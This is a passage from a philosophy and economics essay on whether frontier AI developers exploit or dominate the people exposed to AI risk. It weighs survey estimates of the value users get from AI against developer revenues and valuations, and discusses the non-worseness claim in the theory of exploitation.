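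One reply is that the customer buys the sandwich because it is food, a reason that has nothing to do with the seller's power. Vrousalis says something like this about Arneson's own example of the only surgeon in a remote region, who charges a modest price for a life-saving operation. He argues that she need not dominate her patient, and that we would need to know more about their circumstances to tell. But the same reply would clear the rescuer of dominating the woman in the pit, since she also has an excellent reason to get out that has nothing to do with him. His power explains only why she agrees to work for $2 a day, just as the seller's control of the sandwich explains why his customer pays for it.

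Vrousalis's condition about labour gives a better answer. If the price of the sandwich represents about as much work as went into making it, the customer has not served the seller for nothing, and there is no exploitation. This works, but it makes the definition depend on what each side gives and gets, even if not on fairness. A view meant to be about power rather than shares therefore needs a rule about shares, at least in economic cases.

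Vrousalis (2022), in *Exploitation as domination*, also holds that domination of this kind is found throughout capitalist relations between consenting adults, and that neither unfairness nor defective consent explains it. Readers who accept this will not be troubled if ordinary wage labour turns out to be exploitative, but others will want to know why a decent job at a good wage should be classed with the pit case.

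Vrousalis (2016) objects that if exploitation is just unfair treatment, the word adds nothing. He gives the example of a refugee who hides in a stranger's boat while the stranger rows it across a river. She may take unfair advantage of him, but she has no power over him, and it would be strange to say that she exploits him.

Together, the two objections suggest that exploitation requires both power and an unfair share. The sandwich seller has some power but charges a fair price, the stowaway takes something for nothing but has no power, and neither looks like an exploiter. The clearest exploiters, such as the man at the pit, have power and take an unfair share. The survey by Ferguson and colleagues about mug sales also fits this view. Power without an unfair share can still be wrong, as in the case of the kind master, but it may be better to call that wrong domination and keep "exploitation"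 for cases where the master also profits unfairly.

### An even split or a veto

Suppose the exposed can choose between two arrangements for dividing the surplus of 100. In the first, they get 50 and the developer gets 50, but the developer can change the division or the level of risk whenever it likes. In the second, they get 30 and the developer gets 70, and it can change neither without their agreement. (Some proposals for public ownership with voting rights would have roughly this effect.)

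Someone who cares only about shares will take the 50, while someone who cares about domination has a reason to take the 30 and must decide whether control is worth giving up 20. Part of the value of control is insurance against the developer changing its mind. If the worst the developer would do is go back to leaving them 20, the even split is better on average unless the chance of this is above two in three. If it might instead take a gamble that left them at −50, the two arrangements are equal on average when the chance of this is one in five. The more harm a developer could do by changing its mind, the less anyone needs to believe that domination is wrong in itself to prefer control.

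A republican values control for more than the insurance it provides. The kind master's slave would want his freedom even if he were certain the master would stay kind. But people could reasonably disagree about whether he would give up two-fifths of his income for it.

A veto would not merely reverse the domination, because the exposed would use it to decide what dangers they themselves face, which is different from running the developer's life. Maheshwari and Nyholm count risks that people take on their own terms as free of domination for this reason. Arneson describes a reversal in which a husband made his unemployed wife watch horror films and, now that she has the good job, has to sit through her romantic comedies. Arneson sees nothing wrong in this, since it makes the overall result fairer, but Vrousalis compares it to a couple who enslave each other on alternate days.

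However, a veto for the exposed as a group does not give each of them a veto. In the earlier breakdown, where only the bystanders lose, users and contributors could outvote them two to one and approve the release. A bystander would still lose 5, but she would be at the mercy of her neighbours instead of a company. She might reasonably care less about who decides than about a rule that forbids both the developer and the voters from leaving her worse off than if the system had never existed.

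## Who gains from frontier AI, and compared with what

A rule against leaving anyone worse off depends on facts about who gains and who loses, and so does a complaint about unfair shares. The worked example only assumes that the developer nets 80 and the people exposed to the risk net 20. Economists who have tried to measure what users get from AI think that users have so far gained much more than the companies. The example's split can still seem realistic because investors value the leading companies at more than a trillion dollars each.

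### What users would take to give it up

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and kept 1,908 of the second group after discarding unreliable responses.

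One answer shows only whether that person values the tools at more or less than the offer. But fewer people refuse as the offers rise, so the researchers could fit a curve to the share who refuse each offer. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve between $0 and $500. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that people who give up a product also stop paying for it, so these amounts are what users gain after the cost of any subscription.

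| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.40 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total gain to users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean monthly valuation times the number of users times 12 months. If every user had the median valuation, the total for 2026 would be $11.40 × 115 million × 12, or about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total because a few people who value AI very highly add a lot to the gains. The median is a better guide to the typical user, who would give up AI for a month in exchange for about $11.40.

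About 12% of people refused even $500. The mean counts each of them at $500, so they contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50. If some of them value AI at thousands of dollars a month, the total is too low. But the offers were hypothetical, so some people may have refused amounts they would accept if the money were real, which would make the total too high. The total also leaves out users over 64, because the researchers applied user numbers from a separate survey only to adults under 65.

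In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion. The total had grown since March because more people used the tools, while the average value users placed on them fell slightly.

### Revenue, costs and profit

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that consumers capture most of the gains, because the $183 billion total is far larger than what developers earn. But their figure for developers' earnings is about $14 billion, a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending for that year, and the companies' revenue has since grown well beyond it. According to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $17 billion that quarter. At that pace the two would bring in about $108 billion a year. The $108 billion isn't directly comparable with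 the $183 billion, because it includes sales to businesses and to people outside the United States.

We also have to subtract costs from revenue to find the developer's gain. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a service worth $60 to her gains $40. If serving her costs the developer $25, the developer loses $5 and their combined surplus is $35. A free user who values the service at $15 and costs $2 to serve adds $13 to the surplus and nothing to revenue. Most users pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts paying ChatGPT customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

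OpenAI's 2025 accounts come from leaked documents, which Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, which Reuters summarises in *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | over $8 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
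| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not quite comparable. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Anthropic's headline losses look far worse than its operating losses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of the loss came from bonds that lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's estimated value rises, the shares promised to lenders are worth more, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. But if a company's owners count as part of the developer, little has been lost,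 because the lenders who are about to become owners gained what the company "lost". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable and points out that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

Operating losses are a better measure, although they include spending meant to pay off later. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.1 billion and recorded $7.5 billion as the direct cost of that revenue. It lost money mainly because it also spent $19.2 billion on research and development. More than half of that $19.2 billion went to Microsoft, so suppliers may be keeping part of what users pay. Some suppliers are also becoming owners. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies have agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares if its stock market listing goes ahead, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar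 pierde și mai mulți bani*. A developer's operating loss therefore doesn't show that all its owners have done badly.

### What a trillion-dollar valuation measures

By November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's planned share price implied about $1.4 trillion. These figures are estimates of future profits, discounted because investors prefer money sooner and with less risk. An investor who pays $1.25 trillion for a company and wants a 10% return needs it to earn the equivalent of $125 billion a year in profit, forever. OpenAI was losing more than $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

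Estimates of this kind can change quickly. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and by September the company expected more than twice that. In October, after it disclosed some of its finances, some investors cut their estimate from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The benefits users got from its AI did not fall by $500 billion that week. An owner who sells shares at a high price makes a real gain, but the new investor pays for it, and money from users covers it only if the company eventually earns the expected profits.

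Past innovators have usually kept very little of the gain from their innovations. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared productivity growth with profits above a normal return on investment across most of the American economy from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year, and assumed that this share then shrank by a fifth each year as rivals caught up. Over the life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2% of the total gain (1.3% to 3.3% on his other estimates). Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices.

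Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected internet entrepreneurs to keep much more than 7% of the gains from their technology. Nordhaus calculates that keeping half or more would have made their companies worth an extra $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise in their market value between 1995 and 2000. Keeping 7% would have added about $410 billion.

AI developers may do better than the average innovator, as drug companies do. Nordhaus expected internet profits to disappear partly because it was easy to start a competing firm, but few firms can afford to train a frontier model. Those few could still compete fiercely, though. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude place similar values on their tools, which suggests that many would switch, and OpenAI has already cut prices to win business customers. Nordhaus's 2.2% is a share of the savings from cheaper production, with nothing subtracted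 for harm to third parties, so it doesn't measure how the people exposed to the risk have fared.

### Who is missing from the survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed only people who use AI. By their figures, 44% of American adults under 65 do not. Some non-users may benefit indirectly, for example from a new medicine, and others may only bear the risk.

The answers are also weak evidence of how much AI risk harms the users themselves. Giving up a chatbot for a month doesn't protect your local hospital from a cyberattack. Someone who is terrified of AI can consistently refuse $200 to give it up, since she would lose the tool and still face the same danger.

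The same applies to lost work. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators will not get them back by cancelling her own subscription, and she may need it more than before to compete for the remaining work. About a fifth of the people in the March survey thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues subtract nothing for lost work, and they state that their study is not a full account of welfare.

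Most users live outside the United States. If ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers are 8.5% of its weekly users, it has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about ten times the number of American users in the survey estimates. Their total gain could easily exceed $183 billion, though many are much poorer than the American users and might accept less money to give up ChatGPT. The survey estimates also leave out businesses. More than half of the 500 largest American companies each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. These companies may pass their savings on to customers, keep them as profit or spend them on something else.

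Some of these omissions make the estimate too low and others make it too high, so the true gain to the people exposed to the risk could be far more than $183 billion a year, or it could be negative.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

A person who gives up a product while everyone else keeps it may be worse off than she would be if nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then as part of a group. The researchers could later make students an offer and hold them to their answers, so the choices had real stakes.

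| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Others taking part on campus are also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus leaves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user would pay to be rid of TikTok, provided that the others left too, even though the first row alone makes it look as if these students gain a lot from it. Many used the platforms because they were afraid of missing out, and that fear grows as more people join. Students who did not use the platforms would pay even more to remove them, so other people's use seems to have made non-users worse off.

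The sample included only students, and their answers are not all consistent. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have it removed from campus for a month, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Still, a general dislike of phones can't explain the results, since only 5% of participants wanted a world without map apps.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' question is like the one in the first row, because it asks each user to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. An earlier paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), argues that when a product affects people who don't use it, the right comparison is with a world without the product. Frontier AI clearly affects people who don't use it, if only by putting bystanders at risk.

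Some evidence suggests a similar trap with AI in education. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay much more when they thought other teenagers were using AI. In the working-paper version, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), the researchers also told parents about possible harms of unstructured use. This did not reduce what parents would pay, but it made them more likely to favour banning AI in schools. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, a fifth of the parents who supported a ban but allowed their children to use AI said they feared their children would fall behind.

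It does not follow that most users want AI to disappear. Planning a holiday with a chatbot is more like using a map, because it matters little whether the neighbours do the same. A freelance translator's position is closer to that of the parents. If AI lets every translator work twice as fast and clients halve what they pay per page, she earns the same as before, but she would lose her living if she alone gave it up. She might demand a lot of money to stop using a tool that has not raised her income. Her clients gain because they pay half as much. So the survey total may overstate what users like her get from AI and miss some of the benefit to other people.

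### Which world to compare with

The students' answers changed sign when the comparison changed, and the same happens in the worked example. The last row of this table also assumes that the people exposed to the risk already have an older system that brings them benefits of 25 with an expected harm of 4.

| Fast version compared with | The exposed are | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 20 better off | Whether they gain from AI at all |
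| The slower, safer version | 8 worse off | What the developer's choice of version cost them |
| The older system | 1 worse off | Whether this release helped them |

The 20 is the right figure for showing that both sides benefit from the dealing, but it is not a reply to a complaint about which version was chosen. The 8 does not show that AI has harmed the exposed people overall.

Critics also need a reason for comparing the fast version with the slower one, because there is always an alternative that would be better for the people exposed to the risk. They are 10 worse off than they would be with a system that had the same benefits and no risk. Perhaps nobody could build such a system, whereas the slower version was possible and would have left the developer with 62. But being possible can't be enough to make an alternative the right baseline, because the developer could also have released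 the fast version and given away 79 of its 80. Anyone who uses that as the baseline is claiming that the exposed were entitled to the money, and has to defend that claim with a view about fair shares.

The older system matters because developers decide whether to release the next model, not whether AI should exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about giving up all AI tools, so a total of $183 billion, even if exactly right, can't show that any particular release was good for users. In the table, if the new model replaces the old one, the people exposed to the risk lose 1 but are still 20 better off than they would be without AI.

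### Losers inside an average

Even with the right baseline, some people can lose when the average gain is positive, like the bystanders in the earlier breakdown. Suppose ten people each bear an expected loss of 1, and only five of them use the system, gaining 6 each.

| | People | Benefit each | Cost each | Net each | Net for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Non-users | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
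| Everyone | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The totals match the worked example, but half of the exposed people, the non-users, lose. Their prospects were poor from the start and anyone could have identified them beforehand, so they differ from someone who accepts a good gamble and has bad luck. The users could give them 1 each and still net 4, but that helps the non-users only if somebody actually pays.

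The survey figures suggest that many people could actually lose. Spread over all 206 million American adults under 65, the $172 billion comes to about $70 a month each. If AI also exposed each of them to a risk they considered as bad as losing $12 a month, the average adult would still be about $58 ahead. But the median user values AI at only $11.40 a month, so more than half of users would lose. If non-users get no indirect benefit, they would all lose too, and about 72% of adults would be worse off.

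Nobody knows whether the true cost is $12 a month, but the risk would not have to be very large for the cost to be that high. If someone would pay $100 a year to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying that year, a yearly risk of about 1 in 70,000 costs her $12 a month.

### How the shares look so far

If we count only American users and the developers, the developers almost certainly don't receive 80% of the gains at present. If the survey's estimate of $183 billion a year for users were the other 20%, developers would have to net $732 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year worldwide, and both were still making operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Google and the other developers can hardly make up the difference. Even if the survey overstated users' gains tenfold, developers would need a yearly profit of $73 billion.

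It is much less clear whether the exposed as a whole have gained, because the $183 billion includes no deduction for risk or lost work. If those costs came to $180 billion a year for Americans, the exposed would net only $3 billion, ignoring any benefits to non-users, and a fairly modest profit for developers would be the larger share. If the costs were $200 billion, the exposed would have lost overall and would have no gain to compare with the developers'. So critics can only say, for now, that developers may be keeping most of the net gain, and developers can't say that the exposed as a whole have gained.

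If a company trains a model on an illustrator's drawings without paying, the illustrator's complaint does not depend on how the overall gains are split. That split may also change. For OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion to be 2.2% of the gains from its products, those gains would need a present value of about $57 trillion. Investors at that price must expect either benefits on roughly that scale or a much larger share for the company than innovators have usually kept. If they expect the larger share, the survey totals for 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to how much users will keep later.

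## Whether unfair benefit can be worse than doing nothing

Suppose everyone exposed to AI risk turns out to have gained, but developers have kept more than a fair share. A developer could still appeal to the non-worseness claim, which covers only deals that both sides accept and that harm nobody else. So suppose for now that there are no bystanders, that everyone exposed agrees to the deal, and that an even split would be fair. The developer has three options.

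| Option | Net to the exposed | Net to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Unfair deal | 20 | 80 |
| Fair deal | 50 | 50 |

The dispute is over whether a developer that makes the unfair deal behaves better or worse than one that makes no deal.

### The paradox of exploitation

Most people would accept each of these four claims, but they cannot all be true:

- A deal is permissible only if it is fair.
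- Permissible acts are morally better than impermissible ones.
- A deal that benefits both sides, with their consent and without harm to anyone else, is morally better than no deal.
- Nobody ordinarily has a duty to make a deal just because both sides would gain from it.

In what Ferguson calls the paradox of exploitation, an unfair deal is impermissible because it is unfair, yet it is better than no deal because both sides gain. Making no deal could be permissible only if it were better than the unfair deal, and it isn't. So making no deal is also impermissible, and the developer has a duty to make the fair deal. By the same reasoning, a man who walks past a fruit stall does wrong if he and the seller would both have gained from his buying an apple.

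Wertheimer himself claimed only that a beneficial deal is not worse than no deal. The conflict remains, because if the two were equally good, a permissible act would be no better than an impermissible one.

The word "ordinarily" excludes cases where someone already has a duty. If Alice steals Bob's car and offers to sell it back cheaply, he gains by paying, but she has a duty to return it for free. A developer that had taken something from people without a right to it would be in Alice's position, so the paradox would not arise.

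One response is to accept a duty to deal, as a utilitarian might, who thinks we should always do whatever produces the most good. But such a duty would be extremely demanding, and it would imply that people who have nothing to do with sweatshops behave worse than sweatshop owners. Berkey defends a narrower duty in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2021). He accepts the core of the non-worseness claim, but argues that firms which benefit from global injustice must help the people it disadvantages. On his view, these firms were never free to do nothing, so they can't defend their terms by saying they could have done nothing. His argument leaves open what to say about firms that have no such duty.

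### When a better option was available

Ferguson himself solves this by weakening the third claim. He says that when beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them is better than no deal, but not necessarily all of them. The fair deal then ranks first, no deal second and the unfair deal last. Nobody is obliged to make a deal, and the unfair deal is still wrong. It ranks below no deal only because the developer could have offered fairer terms and chose not to.

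An option nobody chose can change how the other two compare. This may seem strange, but an example in Parfit's (1996) *Acts and Outcomes* makes it easier to believe. Suppose you could save one of a stranger's arms, but only by making a great personal sacrifice. If the same sacrifice could have saved both arms, saving only one would be wrong, although doing nothing would still have been permissible. Parfit concludes that whether saving one arm is worse than doing nothing depends on what else you could have done.

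The stranger would disagree with this ranking, since he would rather keep one arm than none. Ferguson's ranking has the same problem, which grows as the unfair deal improves. If only an even split is fair, a developer that left the exposed with 49 would behave worse than one that left them with nothing. Even if any share from 40 to 60 were fair, leaving them with 39 would still be worse than leaving them with nothing.

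Bailey (2011), in *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts*, denies that an act must be permissible just because it leaves people better off than some permissible alternative would. He thinks people have reason to deny this whether or not they judge acts only by their results. Saving one arm helps the stranger more than doing nothing does, but it can still be wrong. So a critic of the unfair deal can admit that it is better than no deal for the people exposed to the risk and still call it wrong.

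If the critic also admits that benefiting someone unfairly is morally better than doing nothing, he must give up the claim that permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones. Ferguson thinks this is a serious drawback. If what makes acts right has nothing to do with what makes them good, it is hard to see why we should care about doing right. And if moral rules exist to promote something good, it seems odd to follow one when breaking it would promote more of that good.

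Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that this argument is circular because it assumes that only the value of outcomes matters morally. Someone can think it matters that they act fairly without thinking that we should maximise the number of fair acts in the world. Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, adds that some of the apparent conflicts between ordinary moral beliefs and Ferguson's principle depend on further theoretical assumptions. This reply seems right, but it shows only that people can consistently reject the principle, not that they should.

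### Duties that begin with the deal

Many people would say you may refuse to deal with someone, but if you do deal, you must deal fairly. Zwolinski finds it puzzling that an employer should owe a worker more just because he has hired her.

Faraci agrees that some duties of this kind would be bizarre. For example, a rule that you need not give to charity, but must give a tenth of your income if you give anything, would punish people for being a little generous. An employer's case is different because he and the worker produce something together, and only then must they decide how to divide it. He owes her more not because he has been kind, but because part of what he is keeping is hers.

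Kates argues that sweatshop owners must pay a non-exploitative wage even though the relationship is entirely optional. An argument based on what people produce together fits illustrators who license their drawings to an AI developer, since their work goes into the model. It is a weaker fit for a user who only asks for holiday plans, because she is buying something that others made. If the developer overcharges her, the explanation of why that is unfair has to rest on the price, not on her contribution.

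In *The Exploitation Problem* (2019), Horton asks whether we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them, given that exploitation is wrong even when they consent. Muñoz describes Horton's example in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, with no breaks, and he gladly accepts. Offering these terms seems wrong, and keeping your $1,000 seems permissible. Yet it seems hard to believe that you ought to keep the money rather than make the offer.

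In a similar case from Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one, and either will crush your arms. You may keep your arms and save nobody, but saving only one child would be wrong. For this case, Horton proposes that anyone willing to lose their arms must save both children. One odd result is that people who make sacrifices for others never do more than their duty, because their willingness to make the sacrifice makes it a duty.

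Horton treats Bob's case differently. A hundred days of hard labour are worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could give Bob shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton holds that if you can spare someone a serious harm without making anyone worse off or violating any other moral constraint, you must. On this view, keeping the money is also wrong, and exploiting Bob can be better than doing nothing but still impermissible.

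Muñoz objects that there may be no way to break even. Suppose contract law gives you only three options: keep the money, give it to Bob or put him in the sweatshop. Exploiting him still looks wrong, but giving him the money now leaves you worse off than keeping it. Muñoz gives the real example of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong who work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave within two weeks of quitting unless they find another employer. The government could hardly work out which policy would leave it exactly as well off as having no such workers, but this doesn't make the present arrangement acceptable.

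His own solution is to deny that you always ought to do something permissible rather than something wrong. He thinks permissibility depends both on reasons and on what he calls prerogatives, which allow you to do something without counting in favour of it. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, so you may save nobody, even though you have more reason to save one child. But you have no prerogative to save one child instead of two, because you would lose your arms either way.

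This works well for the children, but exploitation is harder. Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from you, whereas a developer that moves from the unfair deal to the fair one gives up 30. Someone who applies Muñoz's idea to the developer has to explain why it may refuse to invest its money but may not insist on keeping that 30. The obvious answer is that the developer never had a fair claim to the 30, which brings back the question of fair shares.

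### What the employer may do and what others may stop

Faraci thinks that much of the appeal of the non-worseness claim comes from confusing whether outsiders should close a sweatshop with whether its owner is acting wrongly. Even if outsiders should leave the sweatshop open, because closing it would take away the best jobs its workers can get, the owner may still be acting wrongly, since the owner has an option that outsiders lack.

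| Outcome | Can the owner bring it about? | Can outsiders bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| No job | Yes | Yes |
| Unfairly paid job | Yes | Yes, by not interfering |
| Fairly paid job, offered willingly | Yes | No |
| Fairly paid job, imposed by force | No | Yes, but at the cost of the owner's freedom |

The owner has no excuse for treating the worker unfairly, because he can help her without doing so. Outsiders, if they may not use force, have to choose between an unfairly paid job and no job, and they can reasonably put the worker's welfare first. Faraci constructs a theory on which both judgments follow from the value of outcomes alone. On this theory, welfare counts for more than fairness when you cannot have both, and for less when you can. He admits that these weights are ad hoc, but uses them to show that a consequentialist could consistently condemn the owner and still leave the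 sweatshop open.

This argument depends on the assumption that outsiders cannot get the owner to offer fair pay willingly. Faraci assumes this for the sake of argument and acknowledges that critics will question it, since some kinds of pressure may improve conditions without anyone losing a job. If such pressure works, outsiders have better options than those in the table, though whether governments can apply it is a separate question.

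Barnes objects on different grounds in *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (2013), arguing that even if exploitation brings poor people benefits they could not otherwise get, there is still a duty to change the conditions that make it possible. The non-worseness claim does not account for this duty, because it compares only a deal with no deal. Defenders could answer that the claim was never meant to cover everything we owe the poor, but this makes it much less useful to an employer who wants to show that he owes them nothing more.

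As Landstrom notes, philosophers have also debated the claim in relation to clinical research. Erik Malmqvist argued in 2017 that exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them if it takes advantage of unjust background conditions. A drug company that tests its product in a clinic without medicines profits from the shortage, unlike a company that runs no trial there. That difference is real, but it may matter less to the patients than whether they get treated, and someone could think that profiting from an injustice is less bad than leaving its victims without help.

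### People who wanted the unfair deal and did not get it

Berkey argues in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* that if people would rather accept an unfair deal than have none, those the exploiter turned down may also have a complaint. In the earlier example, a man demands ninety per cent of a dying woman's future earnings for a $10 drug. Suppose now that ten people need his only dose, and all ten beg him to choose them. One gets the dose on his terms and the other nine die. It would be strange if only the survivor had a complaint.

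None of the nine can complain that the man who had the dose failed to give it to her in particular. But Berkey thinks the man had a duty to all ten to sell it to one of them at a reasonable price, and that he wronged them all by breaking that duty.

Sweatshops are a harder case, because most people think firms have no duty to hire. Suppose a firm hires 500 people on unfair terms from 10,000 applicants. The other 9,500 are worse off than the workers it hired, and their presence helps the firm keep wages low. Berkey suggests that when the firm decides to hire anyone from the group, it takes on a duty to everyone in the group to pay fairly. He would also include people in other cities where the firm could have opened its factory.

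One difficulty is how the firm should put things right. If it underpaid each of the 500 workers by $1,000, it could pay each of them that amount. If it instead divided the same money among all 10,000 applicants, each would get $50. The workers might reasonably object that only they did the work. The firm may have wronged the other applicants in some way, but it is harder to believe that they have an equal claim to the missing wages.

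A similar problem could arise for a developer that buys licences from 500 illustrators when thousands would have accepted the same low fee. The illustrators it doesn't choose help to keep the fee down, and on Berkey's view they have a complaint even if the developer never uses their work.

### Whether consent removes the complaint

All of these replies assume that an unfair share wrongs the person who receives it. Ferguson came to doubt this, as his smartwatch example suggested. If people can validly agree to unfair terms, unfairness alone cannot explain what is wrong with exploitation. He calls this the grounding problem and argues that the wrong depends on whatever makes the victim's consent invalid.

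He considers fraud, pressure and coercion. An employer may lie about wages, or a salesman may rush a customer so that she doesn't notice a bad price. A man who finds someone drowning may threaten to leave her unless she pays a fortune. The threat is coercive because he has a duty to save her. In each case, the lie, pressure or threat enables the exploiter to take an unfair share.

Many sweatshop workers, however, know the terms and have time to consider them. If the employer has no duty to hire them, he does not coerce them by threatening to walk away. Ferguson concludes that their consent may be valid and that the employer might not be wronging them. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues instead that an exploiter can't dismiss a victim's claim to redress by pointing out that she benefited and consented.

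Workers may have a right to fair pay that they cannot give up, as with a legal minimum wage, but Ferguson doubts that their interests can support such a right. A fair job serves a worker's interests best, an unfair job less well, and no job worst. If her interests are strong enough to give her a right against the unfair job, they should also give her a right against being left with no job, which few people think she has.

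But this argument leaves out how the right would change the employer's choices. In the AI example, suppose the exposed could not agree to less than 50. The developer would have to choose between the fair deal, which gives it 50, and no deal, which gives it nothing. If it chose the fair deal, the exposed would get 50 instead of the 20 they would get from the unfair deal. They would gain on average if the chance of the developer choosing the fair deal were above 40%, since 50 × 0.4 is 20. So a right they can't give up might serve their interests even though each of them would be tempted to give it up.

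Faraci has a simpler reply to the argument from consent. If you owe me $100 and offer me $50, and I take it because I can't make you pay the rest, I haven't released you from the debt. This is clearly true of ordinary debts, but those exist before the offer. An employer who had no duty to hire anyone owes the worker nothing until they make a deal, and she accepts the low wage in that same deal. Faraci's comparison therefore depends on whether fairness sets a minimum for her pay or the agreement decides what the employer owes her. Ferguson's smartwatch example doesn't settle this, because a man who sells his old watch cheaply to a neighbour could easily have sold it elsewhere.

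### How people judge selfish help

The psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain reported four experiments in 2014 on how people judge others who do good for selfish reasons. In one of their stories, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. People judged him more harshly when the workplace was a homeless shelter than when it was a coffee shop, although he did more good at the shelter. Newman and Cain called this effect "tainted altruism".

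They proposed that people compare the two men with different alternatives. People who read about a selfish volunteer at a shelter think of an unselfish one, which they don't do when the selfish volunteer is at a coffee shop. People also judged a company that profited from a charity campaign more favourably when Newman and Cain reminded them that it could have given nothing.

This fits Ferguson's idea that selfish help looks worse than nothing when we have a better option in mind. But a defender of the non-worseness claim can use the same result. If people soften their judgement when they remember that the company could have done nothing, perhaps they condemned it only because they had forgotten that option. The experiments show that the comparison people make affects their judgement, but they can't show which comparison people ought to make.

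They also concern motives more than unfair terms. The man at the shelter makes no deal with the homeless people and takes nothing from them. People may think badly of his character without thinking he should have stayed away.

Ferguson and colleagues did ask about terms in their survey, and found that what people call exploitation depends on unmet needs and earlier injustice as well as unequal gains and monopoly power. This gives Malmqvist's view some support as an account of ordinary thinking. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) reports that such judgements are similar across the political spectrum. That makes them harder to dismiss as partisan, but people on both sides can share a mistake. Someone can also call a sale exploitative and still think it better than no sale.

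A better test of Ferguson's solution would ask people to compare a firm that stays out of a poor country with one that pays unfair wages there. Some would learn that the second firm could easily have paid more, and others that it could not. If Ferguson is right about how people ordinarily think, only those who learn that the paying firm could have paid more should judge it worse than the firm that stayed out.

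### Staying out, entering unfairly and entering fairly

A developer deciding whether to enter the market faces the three options described at the start of this section. All of these views allow it to enter fairly, but they differ on the other two.

| View | Staying out | Entering unfairly | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-worseness claim, with a right to stay out | Permissible | Permissible | Entering unfairly is no worse |
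| Ferguson's weaker condition | Permissible | Wrong | Entering unfairly is worse |
| Horton, if the developer could help at no cost | Wrong | Wrong | Staying out is worse |
| Muñoz | Permissible | Wrong | Entering unfairly need not be worse |
| Ferguson on consent, if consent is valid | Permissible | Permissible | Depends on more than the unfair terms |

Muñoz's answer seems the most plausible for a developer that could afford to be fair. People who gain 20 have some reason to be glad that it entered, but they can still ask why it kept the other 30. Their complaint is about the terms, not the decision to enter, so it isn't answered by pointing out that they would have had nothing if the developer had stayed out.

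Horton's principle is less likely to apply to a real frontier system, because it requires help that burdens nobody and such a system puts bystanders at risk. A developer also can't know in advance whether it will break even, as OpenAI's losses show.

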